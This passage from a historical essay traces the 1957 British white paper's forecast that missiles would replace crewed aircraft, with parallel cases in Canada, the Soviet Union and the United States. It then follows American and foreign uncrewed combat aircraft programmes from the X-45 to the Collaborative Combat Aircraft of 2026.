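Of the four aircraft Airminded lists, only the SR.177 was clearly cancelled because of the white paper. The Fairey Delta 2 was a research aircraft that had already flown and broken the world speed record, and the interceptor that Fairey lost was a much larger design based on it. Whether the P.1121 counts as a cancellation depends on the definition, because the ministry had already told Hawker in January 1957 that it did not want the aircraft. The white paper removed any hope that the ministry would change its mind.

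The official list was even shorter. In November 1957 an MP asked Aubrey Jones, the minister of supply, which military aircraft the new policy had ended. His answer in Hansard (1957) names only a supersonic bomber, a supersonic fighter and a research aircraft. The bomber must be the Avro 730, but the fighter could be either the SR.177 or the Fairey design. Jones had every reason to keep the list short, and admirers of the lost aircraft have reason to make it long, so the best guide is Buttler's account, which gives each project its own date and cause. By that account, the policy clearly ended only two interceptors and two large jet engines intended for fighters flying at twice the speed of sound.

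The policy still damaged the industry. Gibbs reported that the government expected cuts in military projects to release 15,000 aircraft workers within a year. Saunders-Roe had hoped to sell the SR.177 to both Britain and West Germany. After the Germans also withdrew, 1,000 of the company's workers were waiting for notice, according to Learning on Screen's newsreel script *Focus on Aircraft Production*.

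The Avro 730 bomber was cancelled for a different reason from the interceptors. Buttler says planners concluded that it could not survive improving Soviet defences, even though it would have flown very high at two and a half times the speed of sound. They expected Soviet missiles to be effective, but had not decided that British missiles made bombers unnecessary. The United States had the same argument over the B-70 a few years later, at much greater expense.

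### How fighters outlasted the policy

The P.1B, the prototype closest to the production Lightning, first flew on 4 April 1957, the day the white paper came out. The paper allowed the Lightning to continue as a stopgap until missiles were ready. According to Buttler, this curtailed or delayed the aircraft's development considerably. The Lightning reached its first squadron in 1960 and served until 1988.

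The Lightning's intended successor was the Bloodhound, a surface-to-air missile that began service trials at North Coates, on the Lincolnshire coast, in 1958. It worked well enough to stay in service until 1991, three years longer than the Lightning. But it never replaced crewed fighters, because it could protect only the area around its launchers and, like any missile, could not identify a stray aircraft and escort it away.

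There were still plenty of bombers to intercept. Ward had told an MP in February 1957 that crewed bombers "will threaten us for a long time yet" (Hansard, 1957). Thirteen months later he told the Commons that they were still the main threat, and that the range and flexibility of fighters would be needed alongside the new missile (Hansard, 1958). In the same speech he gave an odd description of the Lightning. Its onboard computer would direct the autopilot to the point where it would meet the bomber, and the pilot would be "a directing brain" inside a highly developed guided weapon. Ward was trying to fit a crewed aircraft into the language of the missile age, but he was also describing a division of labour between pilot and computer that later fighters took much further.

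The Soviet Union kept its bombers after it built ballistic missiles. They went on probing British defences until the end of the Cold War, and Russian bombers have done so since. Sandys had assumed that missiles would replace bombers, but a country rich enough to keep both had good reason to do so, because an opponent then had to pay for defences against both. Ward made this point about British bombers and missiles in 1958, and it applied equally well to Soviet ones.

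Fighter Command shrank far more than Sandys had planned. The blog Weapons and Warfare puts it at 600 front-line aircraft in 1956 and 140 in April 1962, half of the 280 in his plan. Government papers cited by Betts give a lower starting figure of 480, so the fall was between 71 and 77 per cent. The policy succeeded for a while in shrinking the force, but within a decade it had failed to stop Britain from buying crewed fighters. The Royal Air Force received American Phantoms at the end of the 1960s, an interceptor version of the Tornado in the 1980s and the Typhoon in the 2000s. Buttler traces the Typhoon to the government's realisation that fighters had uses besides intercepting bombers. In December 2022 Britain agreed with Italy and Japan to develop another crewed fighter, for service from 2035.

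The government never stopped wanting strike aircraft. In March 1958 Ward spoke of "a clear and continuing need" for a new strike and reconnaissance aircraft overseas, and said industry had already sent in designs. The result was the TSR-2, a two-seat aircraft built to fly fast at low level under Soviet radar. It flew in September 1964. A new Labour government cancelled it in April 1965 because it cost too much, although people often treat the cancellation as a sequel to the 1957 policy. To do the same work, the government took an option on a crewed American aircraft, the F-111, and then ordered it, but cancelled the order in 1968 to save money.

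### Blue Streak and the missile that bombers were to carry

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, an MP suggested that events had made the white paper obsolete. Sandys replied that they had "strikingly confirmed" it (Hansard, 1957). The launch did show that large rockets worked, but it didn't show whether Britain could afford to build a good one or whether its opponents would give up bombers.

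Sandys chose Blue Streak, a British ballistic missile, to eventually replace the V-bombers. It burned kerosene and liquid oxygen, which boils away at ordinary temperatures, so crews would have had to fill the oxygen tank shortly before launch. Soviet missiles could reach Britain in minutes. Engineers planned underground launchers, but these could not move, so the Soviet Union could target them. The missile was therefore most useful to a country that meant to fire first, and useless as a deterrent. Its cost also rose. In February 1960, the Spectator's *Defence* called it "already obsolete". The National Archives' *British defence policy 1960*, an official brief, shows a minister accepting the service chiefs' advice that it had "no military value". The government cancelled it as a weapon that April, six months after Sandys had left the defence ministry.

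The same brief proposed replacing it with Skybolt, an American ballistic missile that V-bombers would carry under their wings from about 1965. This would keep the bombers useful, although the government had planned only three years earlier to replace them with missiles. The United States cancelled Skybolt too, in December 1962, after a year of poor tests. Macmillan, still prime minister, persuaded President Kennedy to sell Britain Polaris, a missile fired from submarines, which could stay hidden at sea.

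Polaris took over the main nuclear role from the V-bombers in 1969. Sandys was right that missiles would replace the bombers, much as Northrop had been in 1948, but he had backed the wrong missile, Blue Streak. Betts found an admiral complaining in 1959 that Sandys would do everything he could to stop anyone considering an alternative to it. Sandys's faith in missiles had made him slower than the sceptics in the Admiralty to notice which missile was better.

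### Canada: the Arrow and the Bomarc

The Canadian government came closest to replacing a crewed interceptor with a missile. Its Avro Arrow was a large twin-engined fighter designed to catch Soviet bombers over the Arctic. A British team evaluated it in 1956 and was impressed. Buttler says Britain cancelled its thin-wing Javelin because the Arrow's performance was so far ahead, though Britain never bought the Arrow either. The Arrow first flew in March 1958.

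Prime Minister John Diefenbaker cancelled the Avro Arrow on 20 February 1959, and Avro dismissed some 14,000 workers the same day. He argued that the bomber threat was declining and that missiles had become available sooner than expected. Cost mattered at least as much. Canada wanted only about a hundred aircraft and no other country would buy any, so development costs made each one extremely expensive. A reader commenting on Airminded called the belief that this was the worst decision ever made "a Canadian article of faith".

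Canada replaced the Arrow with the Bomarc, an American surface-to-air missile with a range of several hundred kilometres. The version it chose was designed to destroy bombers with a nuclear explosion, so it did not need to hit them precisely. Diefenbaker's ministers disagreed over whether to accept nuclear warheads. The missiles went without warheads for about two years and could not have shot down anything until a new government under Lester Pearson took delivery of them at the end of 1963.

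In 1961, two years after cancelling the Arrow, Canada went back to crewed interceptors, acquiring 66 second-hand Voodoos from the United States. It retired its Bomarc missiles in 1972 but kept the Voodoos in service until 1984.

The assumption about missile performance, in a broad sense, proved wrong here. The Bomarc could reach a bomber, but it had the Bloodhound's limits, and a nuclear warhead made it unusable for anything short of all-out war. Diefenbaker's judgement about cost holds up much better. Canada never again designed its own front-line fighter, and buying foreign ones gave it adequate air defence for far less. The Arrow affair is therefore good evidence that small countries struggle to pay for advanced fighters, though it does little to show that any country could do without them.

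### Khrushchev's cuts

Nikita Khrushchev went further than Sandys in public. In January 1960 he told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that missiles were replacing almost all military aviation and that the country would cut bomber production and might end it. He proposed reducing the armed forces by 1.2 million people, about a third. That year the government closed Vladimir Myasishchev's design bureau, which specialised in long-range bombers, and transferred its staff to a missile designer.

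Khrushchev had reasons that Sandys lacked for replacing bombers with missiles. Soviet bombers had to fly thousands of kilometres to reach the United States, through dense air defences and without nearby bases, while the United States could attack from airfields all around the Soviet border. Intercontinental missiles removed that disadvantage. But the first Soviet one, the R-7, was huge, took hours to prepare and needed launch sites so expensive that the country built only a handful. Khrushchev announced that missiles would replace bombers well before he had the missiles to do it. The Soviet Union still had only a few dozen intercontinental missiles at the time of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962.

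Missile performance caught up within a few years, and missiles did become the main Soviet nuclear force. But the forecast was wrong about the other jobs of crewed aircraft. The Soviet Union kept thousands of interceptors because the United States had kept its bombers and the border was too long for missile batteries to cover. After Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, Soviet planners began to take seriously the possibility that a European war might start without nuclear weapons. They ordered new crewed aircraft for such a war, including the Su-24 strike aircraft and the Tu-22M supersonic bomber.

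### The B-70

The American case differs because the official who cancelled the aircraft was mostly right about it. The B-70 was a bomber designed to cross the Soviet Union at three times the speed of sound, more than 20 kilometres up, where its supporters thought nothing could touch it. In May 1960 a Soviet surface-to-air missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane flying at about that height. The U-2 was slow, so its loss did not prove that a B-70 would meet the same fate, but height alone was clearly no longer protection. (Another missile fired in the same engagement hit a Soviet fighter that was also chasing the U-2, killing its pilot. Identification was a problem for missile crews on both sides.)

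President Eisenhower had already cut back the B-70 bomber programme, and in March 1961 Kennedy reduced it to a few experimental aircraft. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that ballistic missiles could destroy the same targets more cheaply and reliably. Two B-70s flew, the first in September 1964, and the programme cost about $1.5 billion.

McNamara was right about missiles and cost. American intercontinental missiles worked, were protected in silos and needed far fewer people than bombers did. But that didn't mean the United States could do without crewed bombers. McNamara had kept the older B-52s, and their crews learned to fly low, where hills and the curve of the Earth hid them from radar, and later to launch missiles from outside the defences. He had given up only one design, so if that was a mistake, it did little harm. Britain had stopped work on a whole class of aircraft,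 and had to buy Phantoms from abroad when it reversed its policy.

### Why limited war brought pilots back

All four governments had been planning mainly for a nuclear war. In January 1954 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had announced the doctrine later known as massive retaliation, under which the United States might use nuclear weapons, at places of its own choosing, in response to even a local attack. In such a war, aircraft would fly once or twice, and the side that landed more warheads in the first hours would have done all the damage that mattered.

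Sandys did not think every war would be nuclear. He told the Commons that conventional forces could resist a local attack and that only a direct clash between the great powers was bound to involve "the whole works". But he wrongly assumed that only the great nuclear war would call for a really advanced fighter, and that older aircraft would do in smaller wars. The Soviet Union sold modern aircraft to friendly countries. When Indonesia confronted Malaysia between 1963 and 1966, its air force had Soviet jet bombers and supersonic fighters, and Britain sent Javelin interceptors to Singapore to guard against them. In June 1957 Gibbs had quoted *The Times*, "It is the local conflict that is the real danger", and written that opponents would turn to lesser adventures if nuclear weapons made a great war unthinkable.

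By 1961 the Soviet Union could strike back at American cities, so massive retaliation, the threat to answer even a small attack with nuclear war, had lost much of its credibility. The Kennedy administration adopted flexible response, which called for enough conventional forces to meet an attack at its own level, with escalation only if they failed. NATO made this its official strategy in 1967. Its air forces now had to be ready to fight for days or weeks without nuclear weapons, to win control of the air, and to bomb bridges, airfields and columns of tanks again and again.

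That change reversed the cost comparison between missiles and aircraft, even with no change in technology. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and an aircraft $5 million, and each carries one warhead. In a war that lasts a single flight, the missile costs a fifth as much. In a long conventional war, an air force that loses one aircraft in every 50 flights gets an average of 50 flights from each, so each delivery costs $100,000 in lost aircraft, a tenth of the missile's price. The missile would be cheaper only if the defenders shot down more than one aircraft in five on each flight. Fuel, crews and bases would narrow the gap, but they would have to cost a great deal to close it. Aircraft were also more accurate. The ballistic missiles of the early 1960s commonly missed by a kilometre or more, which hardly mattered with a hydrogen bomb but made them useless for hitting a bridge with ordinary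 explosive.

The Vietnam War tested this reasoning on a large scale. The US Air Force spent years using the F-105, a fighter designed for a single low-level nuclear strike, to drop conventional bombs on North Vietnam, and lost nearly half of all the F-105s ever built. President Johnson and his advisers chose many of the targets themselves and forbade attacks that might kill Soviet or Chinese citizens. Fighter crews often had to see an enemy aircraft before firing at it, although their missiles could hit targets well beyond visual range. Following these political restrictions required someone who could look at a target and, if necessary, hold fire and return with the bombs.

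The B-52s had their hardest test in December 1972, when they flew 729 sorties against the Hanoi area, one of the most heavily defended places in the world. Surface-to-air missiles shot down 15 of them, about 2 per cent of sorties. The losses were painful for the Americans but did not stop the raids, which took place on eleven nights. If the B-52s had been carrying hydrogen bombs instead of conventional ones, a defence that stopped so few would have been worthless, just as Sandys had said of Britain's fighters. Whether a given hit rate counts as a working defence therefore depends on what the bombers are carrying.

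Britain's V-bombers ended their service in a limited war, the Falklands conflict of 1982, when Vulcans built to carry nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union dropped conventional bombs on the runway at Port Stanley. Sea Harriers defended the British fleet and shot down about 20 Argentine aircraft. The Sea Harrier descended from the P.1127, a small experimental jet that replaced the P.1121 at Hawker. Buttler suggests that the P.1127 may have been the best thing to come out of the 1957 white paper.

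### The parts that came true

The forecasters of the 1950s were largely right about nuclear delivery, even in the near term. By 1970 the American, Soviet and British deterrents relied mainly on ballistic missiles. The US Air Force built and ran the American land-based missiles, even though pilots led the service. Britain went further than either superpower. It withdrew its last air-dropped nuclear bombs in 1998, which left submarines as its only means of delivery. Even that change has proved reversible, since in June 2025 the government announced that it would buy twelve F-35As, crewed fighters that can carry American nuclear bombs for NATO.

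The pure interceptor also declined, for roughly the reasons Sandys gave. An aircraft that could climb very fast, fly in a straight line and shoot down a bomber was a poor investment once bombers were no longer the only way to deliver a hydrogen bomb. The United States cancelled its next design, the F-108, in September 1959 and put no specialised interceptor into production after the F-106. Western air forces turned to fighters that could intercept bombers, fight other fighters and attack the ground. The Soviet Union, with its enormous northern frontier, remained the exception and brought the MiG-31 into service in the early 1980s. Britain was a partial exception. Its Tornado interceptor existed mainly to catch Soviet bombers far out over the sea, a job Sandys had expected to vanish, but Britain adapted a strike aircraft for it, keeping most of the parts, instead of designing an interceptor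 from scratch.

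## Programmes to build uncrewed strike aircraft, 1999 to 2026

In the late 1990s American planners began work on an uncrewed combat air vehicle, or UCAV, a jet that would attack defended targets, fly home and go out again. It was meant for jobs where it did not make sense to use a missile, which is lost on every flight. In 1999 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, chose Boeing to build two demonstrators, called X-45A.

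### A third of the deep-strike fleet by 2010

Before either demonstrator had flown, Congress set a goal that one-third of deep-strike aircraft, those meant to attack far inside enemy territory, should be uncrewed. Section 220 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001 set out this goal and another, that one-third of ground combat vehicles should be uncrewed by 2015.

The goal came from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2000), which announced an early version in May of that year and presented it partly as a response to the lessons of the air war over Kosovo. The committee added $246.3 million to speed up the technology for both aircraft and ground vehicles, a small sum for replacing a third of each fleet. This was about 0.6 per cent of the $39.31 billion it approved for military research and development.

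The Air Force's own schedule made it impossible to meet Congress's goal that a third of the fleet be uncrewed by 2010. GAO later recorded that in 2000 the service expected to start product development in 2007 and receive its first UCAVs in 2011.

### How the UCAV outgrew its crate

The first UCAV was to specialise in suppressing air defences. It would attack radars and missile launchers, both those at known positions (planned attack) and mobile ones that appeared during the mission (reactive attack). Reactive attack is much harder because there is so little time to find the targets. GAO's chronology shows that officials changed the schedule and the list of jobs three times in about two years (all dates are fiscal years).

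| Plan | Product development | First deliveries | What the aircraft had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2007 | 2011 | Planned and reactive attacks |
| 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | Planned and reactive attacks |
| 2002 | 2003 | 2007 | Planned attacks only |
| Late 2002 | 2004 | 2007 | Planned attacks, jamming, longer range |

Unusually, the Air Force brought the promised date forward in 2001 because it wanted aircraft sooner. The defence secretary's office then ordered an even earlier date, and the programme dropped reactive attacks to compensate. This sensible trade lasted only months. Air Force planners noticed that the UCAV could take over some of the work of the Navy's ageing EA-6B Prowler, which jammed enemy radars, and Air Force leaders wanted an aircraft that could fly farther and stay up longer.

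Neither addition was simple. Jammers need power, cooling and antennas, which engineers would have had to fit into a small aircraft shaped to reflect as little radar energy as possible. The programme did not plan to demonstrate jamming on a UCAV before product development began.

The extra range did more damage because it undermined the argument that the UCAV would be cheap. Programme officials had aimed to buy the aircraft for a third of the price of a Joint Strike Fighter, the crewed jet that became the F-35, and to cut operating and support costs by at least 75 per cent. The second target depended on keeping the aircraft in storage. Air forces fly their fighters constantly in peacetime, largely to keep pilots in practice, which burns fuel and wears out parts. A UCAV's operators could do most of their practice on simulators, so ground crews could take off its wings, store it in a crate for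 up to ten years, and ship it to a war when needed.

More range required more fuel, which the designers had to put inside the wings. Wings that held fuel had to be permanently attached, so the aircraft no longer fitted in its crate.

An invented example shows how much the saving depended on keeping the aircraft in storage. Suppose a crewed fighter costs $90 million to buy and $4 million a year to support for 30 years, or $210 million in all. A UCAV that met both targets would cost $30 million to buy and $30 million to support over the same period, a saving of 71 per cent. If giving up storage raised its support costs to the fighter's level, the saving would fall to 29 per cent, even if the purchase price stayed the same. In practice support costs might not have risen that far, but GAO expected larger versions to cost more to buy.

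The technology was also far from ready. Boeing had listed 15 technologies, processes and characteristics that the UCAV would need, from secure communications and autonomous operation to affordable software and quick turnaround between flights. By 2003 the Air Force and DARPA rated ten as medium risk, meaning a 30 to 70 per cent chance of working as intended in the first operational aircraft, and the other five as high risk, with a chance below 30 per cent. Multiplying the 15 chances together, even at the top of each band, gives odds of less than one in 10,000 that everything would work. The real odds were better, because the elements were related and engineers could trade one against another, but the ratings still did not justify promising a delivery date.

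Under the 2000 plan, all 15 elements would have reached low risk before product development started, but under the late 2002 plan most would still have been at medium risk and one at high risk. Engineers would have spent about 24 months designing the production aircraft while still testing whether its technology worked, compared with about six months in the original plan. By February 2003 the programme had completed 55 of 160 planned demonstrations, most of them tests of basic flying. It had not begun those in which several aircraft worked together or hunted mobile targets.

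The Air Force then decided that the X-45B, the prototype meant to follow the demonstrators, was too small. Its budget proposal for fiscal 2004 cut all UCAV funding except the money to finish two prototypes already under contract. The defence secretary's office intervened, cancelled the X-45B and merged the programme with a Navy one.

The merged programme would develop two larger aircraft, Boeing's X-45C and Northrop Grumman's X-47B. The X-45C was to weigh 35,000 pounds, nearly three times as much as the X-45A, and strike targets 2,000 to 2,400 kilometres from base, up from about 830. GAO approved of the later start to product development, which would allow more testing, but warned that involving two services would probably add missions. The Navy mainly wanted its UCAV for surveillance, while the Air Force wanted to attack and jam air defences.

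### The joint programme ends

The two X-45A demonstrators flew well. In April 2004 one released an inert guided bomb over a test range in California. In 2005 they divided simulated attacks on air defences between themselves, while an operator on the ground approved the use of weapons. Together they made 64 flights before they were retired that August.

A Pentagon budget decision of December 2004 cut planned funding for the joint programme, now called Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems (J-UCAS), by about $1.1 billion and moved control from DARPA to the Air Force. The Pentagon's four-yearly defence review of February 2006 ended J-UCAS, then the only publicly acknowledged programme building uncrewed strike aircraft. Instead, the Navy would develop an uncrewed aircraft for its carriers, and the Air Force would develop a new long-range bomber for service in 2018. The review nevertheless projected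 that about 45 per cent of the future long-range strike force would be uncrewed, a larger share than Congress had wanted.

In 2010 none of the US deep-strike aircraft were uncrewed. The armed forces were using the remotely piloted Reaper to drop bombs, but it was too slow and too easy to see on radar to reach well-defended targets deep in enemy territory. Defence secretary Robert Gates had stopped the Air Force's new bomber programme in 2009. Its successor, the B-21, first flew in November 2023 with a crew. The Air Force had asked for a design that could also fly without one, but it is buying the B-21 as a crewed bomber, so the mission that section 220 was meant to open to uncrewed aircraft has gone to a new crewed one.

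Growing requirements explain why the cheap UCAV disappeared. They explain the end of the joint programme less well, because GAO had judged that the joint plan greatly reduced the technical risk. By 2006 the Air Force wanted an aircraft closer to a bomber, the Navy wanted one that could land on a ship, and both were paying for much bigger crewed programmes. GAO had warned in 2003 that the F-22 and the Joint Strike Fighter would compete for the same money and that services often declined to fund joint projects. Immature technology is also a partial explanation. The X-45A showed that software could fly a strike aircraft and coordinate it with another, but only over a test range and against simulated threats that did not jam it.

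### The Navy's strike aircraft becomes a tanker

In 2007 the Navy gave Northrop Grumman a contract to build two X-47Bs to test whether a tailless uncrewed jet could operate from an aircraft carrier. Landing on a carrier is among the hardest things naval pilots do, because the runway is short, moving and often pitching. On 10 July 2013 an X-47B landed itself twice on the USS *George H. W. Bush*. On a third approach its software detected a fault in a navigation computer and diverted the aircraft to an airfield ashore, as designed. In April 2015 an X-47B refuelled from a tanker in flight, another first for an uncrewed aircraft.

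The Navy planned to follow it with an operational aircraft under the Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike (UCLASS) programme. Government auditors reported in September 2013 that the service expected to spend about $3.7 billion to develop and field between six and 24 of them by 2020. But officials could not agree on whether surveillance or strike mattered more. One group wanted an affordable aircraft that could patrol for many hours over lightly defended areas. Another, with strong support in Congress, wanted a stealthy bomber that could refuel in the air and attack China's defences from far out at sea. A long, straight wing suits the first job and a tailless stealth shape suits the second, so a compromise design risked doing both jobs badly.

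In its budget proposal of February 2016 the Navy chose neither and turned the programme into one for a tanker, later named the MQ-25 Stingray. It had a good practical reason, because about 20 to 30 per cent of its F/A-18 flights were spent refuelling other fighters. An uncrewed tanker would free those flights for combat missions and extend the range of every jet on the ship. It also needed far less stealth and no authority to use weapons. But the Navy had now given up the uncrewed aircraft most likely to succeed the F-35, ten months after its secretary, Ray Mabus, forecast that the F-35 would be its last crewed strike fighter.

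Boeing won an $805 million contract in August 2018 to build the first four MQ-25s, which the Navy hoped to have ready for operations in 2024. A Boeing prototype refuelled an F/A-18 in June 2021. By 2025 the Navy had postponed operational use until 2027. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $1.75 billion and three aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

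The MQ-25's date slipped by three years even though the Navy had cut its job down to carrying fuel, so overambitious requirements do not easily explain every delay. An X-47B had already landed on a carrier, and an MQ-25 prototype had passed fuel to a fighter. Much of the remaining work was of a kind that also delays crewed aircraft, such as building parts to production standard, testing them and fitting control equipment into ships.

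### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force returned to uncrewed jets in 2016, when its research laboratory hired Kratos, a maker of target drones, to design one cheap enough to lose. The target price was $3 million each, falling to $2 million for orders of 100 or more. Kratos's design, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, flew in March 2019. Research on flying such aircraft alongside crewed fighters led to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* describes the early planning assumption of 1,000 aircraft, two for each of 500 advanced fighters.

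General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A began flight tests in 2025. On 17 June 2026 the Air Force ordered both into production and dropped the Y, which marks a prototype, from their designations. Together the companies are to build at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the service's fighter purchases, would not disclose the price but said it met or beat the goal of a third of an F-35's cost, or under roughly $30 million.

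That is the same fraction the UCAV's managers chose a quarter of a century earlier, but this time the aircraft has a smaller job. In 2025 the Air Force gave its combat radius as more than 700 nautical miles, or about 1,300 kilometres, while the X-45C was to have reached at least 2,000. The first CCAs do not have to cross a continent's defences alone or stay over a target for hours. The Air Force has also revived part of the idea behind the crate, and plans to keep CCAs ready to fly but seldom fly them, since their operators do not need daily flights to stay in practice.

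The U.S. Air Force is buying the software under separate contracts, an arrangement that its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* calls "software sold separately". Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to supply it. The Air Force intends to make its final choice in summer 2027, when the winner's software must be good enough for the first operational unit.

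The service has therefore accepted the kind of overlap that GAO criticised in 2003, ordering aircraft a year before it picks the software that will fly their missions. Buying the two separately limits the risk, because the service can replace disappointing software without scrapping the airframe, but this would not help much if the aircraft needed better sensors or more computing power. In April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off, and General Atomics stopped flying the type for about six weeks while it fixed the software. Helfrich said the crash did not affect the choice of companies.

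The Air Force has tested CCAs with crewed fighters in stages. On 21 October 2025 an F-22 pilot over Nevada used a tablet to control an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone standing in for a CCA. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) called it a first for the Air Force's effort. In the summer of 2026 crewed fighters flew in formation with both new CCA types but did not control them. A fighter pilot first controlled one of the new drones in early October. D'Urso's *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (2026) reported that an F-22 pilot gave an FQ-44 high-level instructions, and the drone's software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks.

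The pilot did not fly the drone by remote control. It was designed this way because a person flying a single-seat fighter has no hands free for a second set of controls. The test involved only one drone, but the plan calls for two or more per fighter. A demonstration with simulated tasks cannot establish how many drones a pilot can direct while also fighting.

### Why the Air Force still ordered the F-47

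The US Air Force had planned to choose a builder for a new crewed fighter in 2024, but Secretary Frank Kendall paused the decision because each aircraft might cost around $300 million, over three times as much as an F-35. The Senate Appropriations Committee responded by recommending that Congress move $557.1 million from the crewed fighter to the uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA).

During the pause, the Air Force studied whether it could do without the fighter and concluded that nothing else would win control of the air against China's defences at an acceptable risk. The Air Force is led largely by pilots, so it had an interest in that conclusion, and most of the analysis is secret. It went ahead with the fighter, the F-47, in March 2025. It plans to fly the first one in 2028 and to buy at least 185.

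The Air Force sought more money for CCAs without taking it from the F-47. Its 2024 plan projected fiscal 2027 requests of $3.74 billion for the crewed fighter and $1.65 billion for CCAs. The actual requests were $5.04 billion and $2.58 billion. The CCA request exceeded the plan by a larger percentage, though the F-47 request exceeded it by more dollars.

The rest of the fiscal 2027 request, which the Congressional Research Service compiled, shows how far crewed aircraft still lead in funding. The figures cover development as well as purchases, so dividing them by the number of aircraft does not give the price of each one.

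| Programme | Crew aboard? | Request, $ billion | Aircraft requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35, all services | Yes | 21.38 | 85 |
| B-21 bomber | Yes | 6.11 | Not listed |
| F-47 | Yes | 5.04 | None, in development |
| F-15E and F-15EX | Yes | 3.85 | 24 |
| CCA | No | 2.58 | Not listed |
| MQ-25 tanker | No | 1.75 | 3 |
| MQ-9 Reaper and a Marine Corps equivalent | No | 0.77 | 5 |

The four crewed programmes account for $36.4 billion, nearly eleven times as much as the CCA and Reaper lines together. But over half of the F-35 money, enough for 53 of the 85 aircraft, depended on a special budget bill that Congress had not passed by September. Without that money, the ratio falls to about seven to one. The table leaves out small drones and one-way attack weapons, for which the Pentagon requested money elsewhere.

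The gap is much narrower by number of aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* reported a request for $996.5 million to buy the first production aircraft but found no quantity in the budget documents. At $30 million each, that would buy about 33, or somewhat more if the price is lower and fewer if much of the money goes to spares and ground equipment. The Air Force requested 38 F-35s and 24 F-15EXs, a total of 62 crewed fighters. It may therefore be buying more than half as many uncrewed combat jets as crewed ones in the uncrewed jets' first year of production.

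Even the long-term plans would leave crewed fighters in the majority. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026), the Air Force had 1,098 fighters in May 2026 on the count Congress uses, below the legal minimum of 1,145, and wanted 1,558 by 2035. If it reached that number and bought all 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed jets would make up 39 per cent of the total. That would be a higher share than Congress sought in 2000, though of a different fleet and decades later. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Composition of the U.S. Military’s Fleet of Fighter Aircraft Through 2040* counts about 3,300 crewed fighters across all the American services today. The 150 CCAs now on order would make up less than 5 per cent of the combined force.

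The law also protects the crewed fleet. It defines a fighter as an aircraft with one or two people aboard, and both the House and Senate versions of the next defence authorisation act would keep CCAs out of the count. Buying CCAs would therefore not reduce the number of crewed fighters the Air Force must keep. Some analysts want Congress to replace the count with a measure of what the force can do.

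The Navy's position is less settled. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested only about $140 million for the F/A-XX, a crewed fighter that would contradict Mabus's forecast. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $920 million to get it built faster, although Congress had earlier pushed the services towards uncrewed strike aircraft.

### Europe and China

European companies went through a similar sequence on smaller budgets. The French-led nEUROn, a stealthy uncrewed demonstrator built with five other countries, flew in December 2012, and Britain's Taranis followed in August 2013. In March 2016 Britain and France announced a joint project worth about £1.5 billion to build a prototype combat drone, but it lapsed within about two years. Both countries instead put their main effort into crewed fighters with uncrewed companions, Britain working with Italy and Japan and France with Germany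 and Spain. By the end of 2025 the French, German and Spanish project was in trouble because of a dispute over which company would lead work on the crewed fighter, not over whether to have one.

In October 2024 France began using what it learned from nEUROn to develop a stealthy combat drone that will accompany an improved version of its crewed Rafale from about 2033. In April 2026 the Netherlands became the first ally to pay for aircraft in the American CCA programme, funding two, according to Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026). Both will remain American property and fly with the US Air Force's experimental unit in Nevada, so for now the Dutch are mainly paying for experience.

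Turkey has gone further with uncrewed combat aircraft. Its Kızılelma, an uncrewed jet that first flew in December 2022, shot down a jet-powered target with a radar-guided missile in November 2025. But Turkey is also developing a large crewed fighter, the Kaan.

China showed a stealthy uncrewed strike aircraft, the GJ-11, at a parade in 2019, and in November 2025 its air force released film of one flying with a crewed J-20 fighter and a J-16D jamming aircraft. A parade in September 2025 included several other uncrewed jets, some apparently meant for air combat. Outsiders do not know how many of these uncrewed aircraft are in service or how much their software can do, and parades are poor evidence of either. There is clearer evidence of China's commitment to crewed fighters. Two new crewed designs appeared in flight in December 2024, and the Congressional Research Service cites analysts who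 think China could have around 1,000 J-20s by 2030.

### From replacing the pilot to flying beside one

The original UCAV was meant to fly a whole mission, from take-off to landing, with little human input. It would find targets using its own sensors and others, while people mainly approved the attacks and judged the damage. An aircraft that accompanies a fighter can do just part of a mission, such as flying ahead with its radar on while the fighter keeps its own off, carrying extra missiles, or drawing enemy fire. If it meets something its designers did not foresee, a person nearby can give it new instructions.

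A fighter can also communicate with a drone tens of kilometres away over a narrow radio beam, which avoids the satellite delay and is harder to jam. The drone's software still has to work without the link when it fails, but perhaps only for minutes, whereas a UCAV deep inside hostile territory might have had to do so for hours.

Helfrich said in June 2026 that the Air Force wanted CCAs to extend the reach of crewed fighters, help them survive and increase the number of aircraft it could field. The need for numbers has become more pressing as fighters have become more expensive. An air force that can afford only about 185 F-47s needs another way to put enough missiles and sensors into the air, and it cannot readily risk an F-47 to locate enemy radars. Cheap uncrewed jets make an expensive crewed fighter easier to justify, so they threaten fewer careers and budgets inside the service than a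 replacement for that fighter would.

That institutional advantage probably helped the CCA, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Turkey and China have different air forces, different politics and a strong interest in overtaking the United States, yet each is also building crewed fighters alongside uncrewed jets. The Belfer Center's *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* argues that replacement will not come soon because designers are building the new drones as companions. Since designers build to governments' requirements, this is stronger evidence of what governments are paying for than of what the machines will be able to do.

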